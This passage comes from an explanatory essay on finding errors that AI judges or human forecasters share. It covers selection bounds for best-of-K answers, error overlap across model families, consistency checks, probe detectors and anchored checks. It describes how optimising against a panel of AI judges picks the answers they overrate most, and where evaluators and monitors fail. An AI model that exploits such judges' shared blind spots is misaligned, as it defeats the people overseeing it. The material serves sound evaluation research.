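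The same could happen with the health ministry's programmes. Suppose a model has read thousands of reports based on the faulty register and almost nothing based on household surveys. Labels that follow the register would fit together very well, probably better than the true ones. Marking each programme by whether the register shows success is a consistent rule even when the register is wrong.

### Choosing the best of many answers

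Even without training, people can optimize for an agreement score by generating many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. If a panel of AI judges rates K answers and an operator picks the one with the highest average rating, that answer may be the best, or it may be the one the judges overrate most.

Afrin and Shihab bound how much this choice can mislead. Let v be the variance of the error in the panel's average rating, and suppose the judges have no constant tendency to be generous or harsh. If extreme errors are no more common than under a bell curve with that variance, the chosen answer's rating exceeds its true quality on average by at most

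√(2v ln K).

The proof starts from the fact that the chosen answer's error can't exceed the largest error among all K answers. The largest of K bell-shaped errors averages at most √(2v ln K). On average, the chosen answer's true quality falls short of the best available answer's by at most twice this amount.

As before, J judges with shared error variance V and private error variance U have v = V + U/J.

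| Panel | v | Bound for 16 answers | Bound for 256 answers | Bound for 65,536 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 judges, large shared error (V = 9, U = 1) | 9.25 | 7.2 | 10.1 | 14.3 |
| 100 judges, same errors | 9.01 | 7.1 | 10.0 | 14.1 |
| 4 judges, no shared error (V = 0, U = 4) | 1 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.7 |

Adding 96 judges to the first panel hardly changes the bound, while removing the shared error cuts it by about two-thirds. The bound grows slowly with the number of answers, K, since squaring K multiplies it by only 1.4. But generating more answers is easy, and the bound grows without limit as K increases.

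The bound is a worst case, and typical results are better. When the answers differ a lot in quality, a high rating often reflects a good answer rather than just a lucky error. In simulations of 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of answers, Afrin and Shihab found that the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound and the average loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its bound.

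Five real judge models also rated a small model's answers to 120 arithmetic word problems, with 32 answers per problem. Only about 3% of the answers were right, but about 37% of the problems had at least one right answer. Choosing by the judges' average rating found a right answer for 10% of the problems. That is about three times the success rate of choosing at random, but it still missed on most of the problems that had a right answer.

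Using all five judges instead of one raised the share of right choices by about three percentage points and reduced the overstatement. More complex ways of combining the ratings didn't clearly find more right answers than a plain average. In a separate test, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

The bound also covers a search that reacts to earlier ratings, as long as the judges' errors meet the same condition at every step. Afrin and Shihab caution that this condition can fail when a model changes throughout training. The judges may then have to rate answers unlike any in the data used to estimate their errors.

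## What can expose an error that every forecaster shares?

More calculations on the same reports won't reveal a shared error, because the reports would look the same if the forecasters were right. To find one, an operator can recruit forecasters who use different evidence, ask questions on which mistaken forecasters may contradict themselves, or compare some answers with an *anchor*. An anchor is evidence about the right answer from outside the group, such as a resolved outcome or an exact checker.

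### Different names, same evidence

Two epidemiologists who rely on the death register are both wrong on 17% of programmes. If the ministry replaces one of them with a colleague who trained abroad and uses different software, but reads the same register equally well, both will still be wrong on 17%. If the replacement surveys households instead and is no more accurate, the figure drops to 6.8% (0.26 × 0.26). With the outsider from the earlier example, who is right 90% of the time, it drops to 2.6%.

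Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that separates these two effects. If two forecasters have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the overlap due to correlation. A more varied pair has a smaller second term, but a larger first term if its members are also less accurate.

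Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, judge claims from five datasets. They measured *false agreement*, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accept. They also used a *linear probe*, a simple formula fitted to claims whose truth is known, to try to read each model's verdict from its activations (the numbers it computes internally). A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and a logistic probe is fitted by logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

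| | Both models from one family | Models from different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

With both probes, mixing model families lowered the correlation but hardly changed false agreement, which also depends on the models' error rates. By the formula, if each model accepts 20% of false claims, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the error rates also rise to 23%, the gain disappears.

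Two of the five families had only one model each. Those models were less accurate than average and appeared only in mixed pairs, which affected the comparison. Without them, mixing families lowered false agreement by about one percentage point with mass-mean probes and not at all with logistic probes. The one-point reduction was no longer statistically significant among models of similar size. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so an operator would learn much more from measuring a pair's errors than from checking who made the models.

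Reading the models' activations didn't make their errors more independent either. Adjusted for how often the models said "yes", false agreement was 13.3% for their direct answers and 9.1% for the mass-mean probes. The probes' rate was lower almost entirely because they were more accurate, and their errors were at least as correlated as those of the direct answers.

Models with different names can also be closely related. Kim and colleagues found that two Llama models with different version numbers gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong, probably because one was built on the other. But models from competing companies can share mistakes too. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) collected 12,000 answers about writing systems from four model families and found that the families over- and underestimated the same features. The developers used different architectures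 and training methods, but all drew on text from the web.

The best controlled evidence that training data affects how much models' errors overlap comes from older image-recognition models. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared a standard model with others that differed from it in increasingly basic ways, from the random starting point through settings, architecture and training objective to the dataset. The errors overlapped less at each step, and least when the dataset changed. All the models compared had 74–78% accuracy, so differences in skill can't explain the trend. Combining the standard model (76.5% accurate) with one trained on different data (75.5% accurate) gave 83.4% accuracy. However, the models trained on different data often had different training objectives too, so the data may not explain the whole effect.

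### Models that have never seen the web

A stronger test for language models would use models trained on different text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. That text should not contain the speed of light that Birge recommended in 1941, which was too low, but it might contain his more accurate value from 1929.

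Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture on web text. Comparing the two models' mistakes question by question could show how much of the overlap in errors comes from the training text, but Levine and colleagues compare only the models' scores. The model trained on older text did worse on average, and removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

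Low accuracy is a serious obstacle to using these models as outsiders. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model, on text from 1700 to 1913 and tested it alongside talkie and a modern model. Most of the questions had four options, so guessing would get about 25%.

| Model | Text up to | Easier science questions | Harder science questions | Choosing how a passage continues |
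|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

A model that is close to guessing will disagree with the others whether they are right or wrong, so an operator learns very little from its disagreement.

Keeping modern information out is also hard. Information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency got into an earlier version of talkie, and some details of the Second World War got into the larger one. Levine and colleagues then used two Claude models to help train talkie to hold conversations, which may have passed on modern habits. Luo and colleagues were stricter. They limited TypewriterLM's training responses to words from the historical source and a short list of function words, but they still had a Claude model write some of the instructions.

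Many misconceptions in old text survive on the web, so a mistake that talkie shares with modern models could be an old one. Text in other languages might add variety. Researchers have trained models on classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840 (*Lüshi-1840* (2026)) and on Polish from before 1918 (*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026)). *Wieszcz-XIX* also describes ChronoGPT, a series with a new cutoff every year from 1999 to 2024. The series is useful for testing forecasts, because a model's training text can't cover events after its cutoff. But it provides little independent evidence, because each year's model can draw on the same older text as the previous one.

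### When two models contradict themselves

An operator can detect some shared errors without an answer key. Suppose two models separately judge the claim that 61 is less than 72 and the opposite claim that it is more. Exactly one claim is true, so if both models accept both claims, each has accepted a false one. The operator can be sure of this without knowing any arithmetic. The earlier argument about two worlds with identical reports still holds, but contradictory reports contain an error in both worlds.

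Gorbett and colleagues use the term *consistency floor* for the share of pairs on which both models accept both claims, because false agreement can't be lower than this. In their example, two models judge 100 pairs of opposite claims and both accept the false claim in 10 pairs. In six of those, both also accept the true claim. The operator can be certain of these six shared errors, but the other four look like correct answers.

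To see how much remains hidden, suppose the two models behave as follows on all 100 pairs.

| What the two models do | Pairs | What the operator can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept both claims | 6 | They share an error |
| The false claim is the only one both accept | 4 | They agree on one claim |
| The true claim is the only one both accept | 70 | They agree on one claim |
| There is no claim that both accept | 20 | They don't share this kind of error |

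The operator sees 74 pairs where the models agree on exactly one claim, but she can't tell which four of these agreements are mistakes. Without answers or further assumptions, she knows only that false agreement is between 6% and 80%. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no calculation on the models' verdicts can narrow this range. In their data, the upper limit was usually too high to be of much use.

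This check misses consistent errors. An epidemiologist who trusts the register will answer "yes" when the ministry asks whether a programme worked and "no" when it asks whether the programme failed, so she doesn't contradict herself even when the register is wrong. Two such epidemiologists would have a consistency floor of zero, although both are wrong about 17% of programmes.

The same happened with AI models. For direct answers, the floor accounted for 71–98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset, partly because the models answered "yes" too readily. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for that, the range was 30–78%. For probes fitted to both claims in each pair, a method that encourages consistent verdicts, the range was 5–77%. So the check finds a smaller share of the errors when the models are more consistent.

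Training doesn't necessarily remove consistent errors. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions all followed a single coherent rule, the models, whatever their size, generally didn't prefer the correct ones. They did prefer correct solutions to those produced by one false rule of a different design, and it is still unclear why.

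A similar check is possible for forecasts that never resolve. If two forecasters each give a 60% chance that a treaty would have prevented a war and a 60% chance that it wouldn't have, both have given 60% to a false claim, because one of the two must be false. But the claims must be exact opposites. "The treaty would have prevented the war" and "the treaty would have caused a war" could both be false. Other mismatched claims could both be true, so a forecaster could accept both and be right.

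### Signs inside the models

Gorbett and colleagues also tried to find the shared errors that the floor misses. They trained a detector on both models' activations to rank the claims both had accepted by how suspicious they were. They measured how often it ranked a false claim above a true one, so guessing would score 0.5.

With mass-mean probes, the detector scored 0.82 on new claims from the dataset it was trained on. On datasets it hadn't seen, it averaged only about 0.65 with either type of probe. In 67 of 428 combinations of model pair and dataset, the mass-mean version did worse than guessing, so it would have pointed the operator to the wrong claims.

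In one dataset of simple factual statements, a reviewer who checked the 10% of jointly accepted claims that a detector ranked most suspicious would have found 78% of the false ones. With a detector built from other datasets, she would have found 38%.

A detector that used only the better model of each pair did slightly better than the one that combined both models' activations, and probes trained to separate true claims from false ones reached 0.90. The activations apparently contained information about each model's own errors, with no special sign that the errors were shared. A simpler score, based on the uncertainty of the less confident probe, reached 0.77 with logistic probes and 0.71 with mass-mean probes. It needed no labels beyond those used to fit the probes.

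A model's activations contain more information than its reports, so they can reveal an error that the model has some evidence against. But if a model had read only the register's version of events, its activations would be identical whether the register was right or wrong, and no detector could distinguish the two cases.

### Checking some of the answers

Anchors avoid this problem if they draw on different evidence. Suppose the ministry can run a randomised trial for some of its programmes, introducing each in districts chosen by lottery and comparing deaths there with deaths elsewhere. It could then pay epidemiologists for matching the trial's result when there is one. For the remaining programmes, it could use a peer-based score or pay everyone the same amount.

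Gao and colleagues show that using the peer-based score can make things worse, even though it rewards effort on questions that nobody checks. Their example is again of students who grade each other's essays and could save effort by grading according to length.

Suppose students grade essays pass or fail, and half the essays deserve to pass. Grading an essay carefully costs 10 cents' worth of effort and gives the right answer 90% of the time, and students make mistakes independently. Every student can also see an essay's length, which is unrelated to its quality. When the teacher checks an essay, a student gets a dollar if her grade matches the teacher's. Either way, she is charged 50 cents, which is what she would average by guessing. Careful students therefore earn an average of 40 cents per checked essay before the cost of effort, and students who grade by length earn nothing on average.

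If students receive a flat payment for unchecked essays, careful grading is worthwhile once the teacher checks a quarter of the essays, because 0.25 × 40 cents covers the 10 cents of effort. If they instead receive correlated-agreement payments for unchecked essays, they earn 32 cents each when everyone is careful and 50 cents when everyone grades by length. A careful student whose classmates all grade by length earns nothing from these payments, so the teacher has to check many more essays to make careful grading worthwhile.

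| Payment for unchecked essays | What the teacher wants to achieve | Share she must check |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Being careful pays, whatever other students do | 25% |
| Correlated agreement | Everyone earns more if all are careful than if all grade by length | 48% |
| Correlated agreement | Being careful pays even if everyone else grades by length | 67% |

Gao and colleagues prove that the flat payment needs no more checks than any peer-prediction method they examined. The proof assumes that, without checks, those methods would pay students more for agreeing on the easy signal than for honesty, even if honesty took no effort. An agreement payment gives students a reason to do what their classmates do, and the checks have to overcome that. If students wouldn't have coordinated on length, flat payments have a smaller advantage. Gao and colleagues report that such a system worked well in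 a large class over three years.

The argument also applies to honest mistakes. In the ministry's case, the outsider would earn 0.40 per checked programme, compared with 0.24 for an epidemiologist who relies on the register. If the ministry pays a flat amount for each unchecked programme, the outsider earns more on average however few programmes it checks. If it uses correlated agreement for the unchecked programmes instead, she earns 0.192 for each while the epidemiologists earn 0.32, so the ministry would have to check more than 44% of programmes for her to earn more than they do.

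Operators also have to decide which answers to check. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*, suggest letting the chance of a check depend on the reports, which could make it easier to catch people who coordinate. Checking mostly disputed answers would save money too, but it would miss the errors that everyone shares, so an operator who wants to find those has to check some unanimous answers.

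### When the anchor is wrong too

Gao and colleagues allow trusted reports to contain random errors but assume that they are right on average. These errors can still mislead an operator who uses the reports to measure how much error a panel's members share. Suppose an answer deserves a 6, and three judges give it 5, 6 and 7. If the trusted report wrongly gives it a 3, the judges appear too generous by 2, 3 and 4 points, as if they shared an error of 3 points.

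Afrin and Shihab show that an anchor's own error systematically inflates a panel's apparent error. The operator can observe only z − η₁, where z is the error in the panel's average score and η₁ is the anchor's error. If the two errors are independent, the variance of this difference is the sum of their variances. Under the paper's earlier formula, z has a variance of 1 for a panel of four judges with no shared error. Measured against an anchor with an error variance of 8.25, that panel would appear to have a variance of 9.25, the same as the panel with a large shared error.

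A second anchor with its own independent error, η₂, solves the problem. The operator multiplies the panel's apparent errors relative to the two anchors and averages the result over many answers:

(z − η₁)(z − η₂) = z² − zη₁ − zη₂ + η₁η₂.

If all the errors average zero and are independent, the last three terms average zero and only z² is left, which is the variance she wanted. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, this estimate was within 0.002 of the true value of 0.625 however noisy the anchors were. (When an operator already knows how an anchor tends to err, she can also build that into the payments, as Liu and Chen (2018) do in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*.)

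Two independent anchors are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate AI judge. When they compared two AI judges from different families, the judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.42 on arithmetic problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one judge must have been a poor guide to the quality of the open-ended answers.

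The method can also need a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab tried to set a guaranteed upper limit on the variance of a panel's error on arithmetic problems, using 80 pairs of answers. The estimated variance was about 0.017, but the safety margin they had to add was 0.61, so the limit was useless. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it to the size of the estimate would take about 80 × (0.61/0.017)², or roughly 100,000 pairs.

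#### Anchors that share the judges' error

The two-anchor method also assumes that the anchors don't share the judges' mistakes. Suppose the judges' shared error has variance 9, and their private errors average out. If one anchor contains a third of the shared error and the other contains two-thirds, the method estimates a variance of (1 − 1/3) × (1 − 2/3) × 9 = 2, which greatly understates the panel's error.

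Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, proposes a way to correct for this. It uses covariances, which measure how strongly two sets of scores rise and fall together. Let K be the covariance between two judges, M₁ and M₂ the covariances between the judges and each anchor, and P the covariance between the anchors. Then

variance of true quality = (KP − M₁M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂).

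If true quality has variance 4 in the example, then K is 13, M₁ is 7, M₂ is 10 and P is 6. The formula gives (78 − 70)/(19 − 17) = 4. Subtracting 4 from K leaves 9, the correct variance of the shared error.

The correction depends on strong assumptions. The judges must share only one error, it must affect them all equally, and all other errors must be independent. If an anchor contains the shared error in full, the denominator is zero and the formula fails. If an error affects all the judges and anchors equally, the method counts it as true quality, as follows from the earlier argument about moving an error into the truth. The method therefore can't detect a misconception shared by all the judges and the people who made the anchors.

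Sunkavalli provides tests for some violations of these assumptions, and neither of the real panels in the study passed the main one. One panel was three people who rated 431 stories, and the other was six AI models from different providers that judged 499 answers. For the AI panel, Sunkavalli built three anchors whose errors had correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7 with the judges' shared error. Without adjustments that require knowing the right answers, the formula gave estimates of 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03, the last of which is impossible for a correlation.

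### How many answers to check

If the ministry can trust its trials completely, it doesn't need many to detect the register problem. Agreement among the epidemiologists suggested that they were right 90% of the time, when the real figure was 74%. Suppose the ministry wants to tell these two possibilities apart with at most a 5% chance of error either way. The usual approximation is

n ≈ {1.645 × [√(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.74 × 0.26)] / (0.9 − 0.74)}² ≈ 58.

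The square roots measure how much chance affects each answer, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a bell curve. An exact calculation gives 62 checked programmes. The ministry would conclude that an epidemiologist is 90% accurate if she makes ten or fewer mistakes on them, and 74% accurate if she makes more. This rule would misjudge a 90% accurate epidemiologist 4.2% of the time and a 74% accurate one 4.7% of the time.

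Adding forecasters is a poor substitute for checking more programmes. If all twenty epidemiologists answer the same 62 questions, the ministry gets 1,240 answers. But the correlation between their errors is 0.53, so the twenty provide only as much information as 1.8 independent forecasters, and their answers only as much as about 112 independent answers.

The ministry would need about 125 programmes to find out whether the outsider is better than an epidemiologist, without knowing either one's accuracy beforehand. It would only have to check the programmes on which they disagree, which number fewer than 40. But if everyone relies on the register, there may be few disagreements worth checking.

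These numbers assume that mistakes on different questions are independent. If the register fails for a whole region at once, 62 programmes from that region could amount to little more than one check. For AI models, *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found no detectable clustering of one model's errors when it answered each question independently. Errors did cluster when all the questions in a test shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. An operator should therefore vary the seed and the examples between questions.

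The fewer questions a shared false belief affects, the more random checks it takes to find it. If the belief affects one question in a hundred, 62 checks have only a 46% chance of including an affected question, and it takes 299 to raise that chance to 95%.

### Questions that nobody can check

All these calculations also assume that the checked questions are typical of the others. They are often not typical, because whatever makes a question easy to check can also make forecasters less likely to be wrong about it. Suppose trials are practical only in cities, where the register is correct for 95% of programmes, compared with 60% in rural areas. An epidemiologist who reads the register correctly 90% of the time would be correct for 86% of city programmes and 58% of rural ones. A thousand city trials would give a precise estimate of the 86% but no information about the 58%.

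The ministry could choose programmes for trials at random from the whole country, even if rural trials cost more. Random selection can't include questions about the next century, because only short-range questions have resolved. What Gorbett and colleagues' detector learned from some datasets often didn't apply to the next, even though all of them had answer keys. An operator who extrapolates from checked questions to uncheckable ones has to assume that forecasters' misconceptions are similar in both, and checking more of the first kind can't test that assumption.
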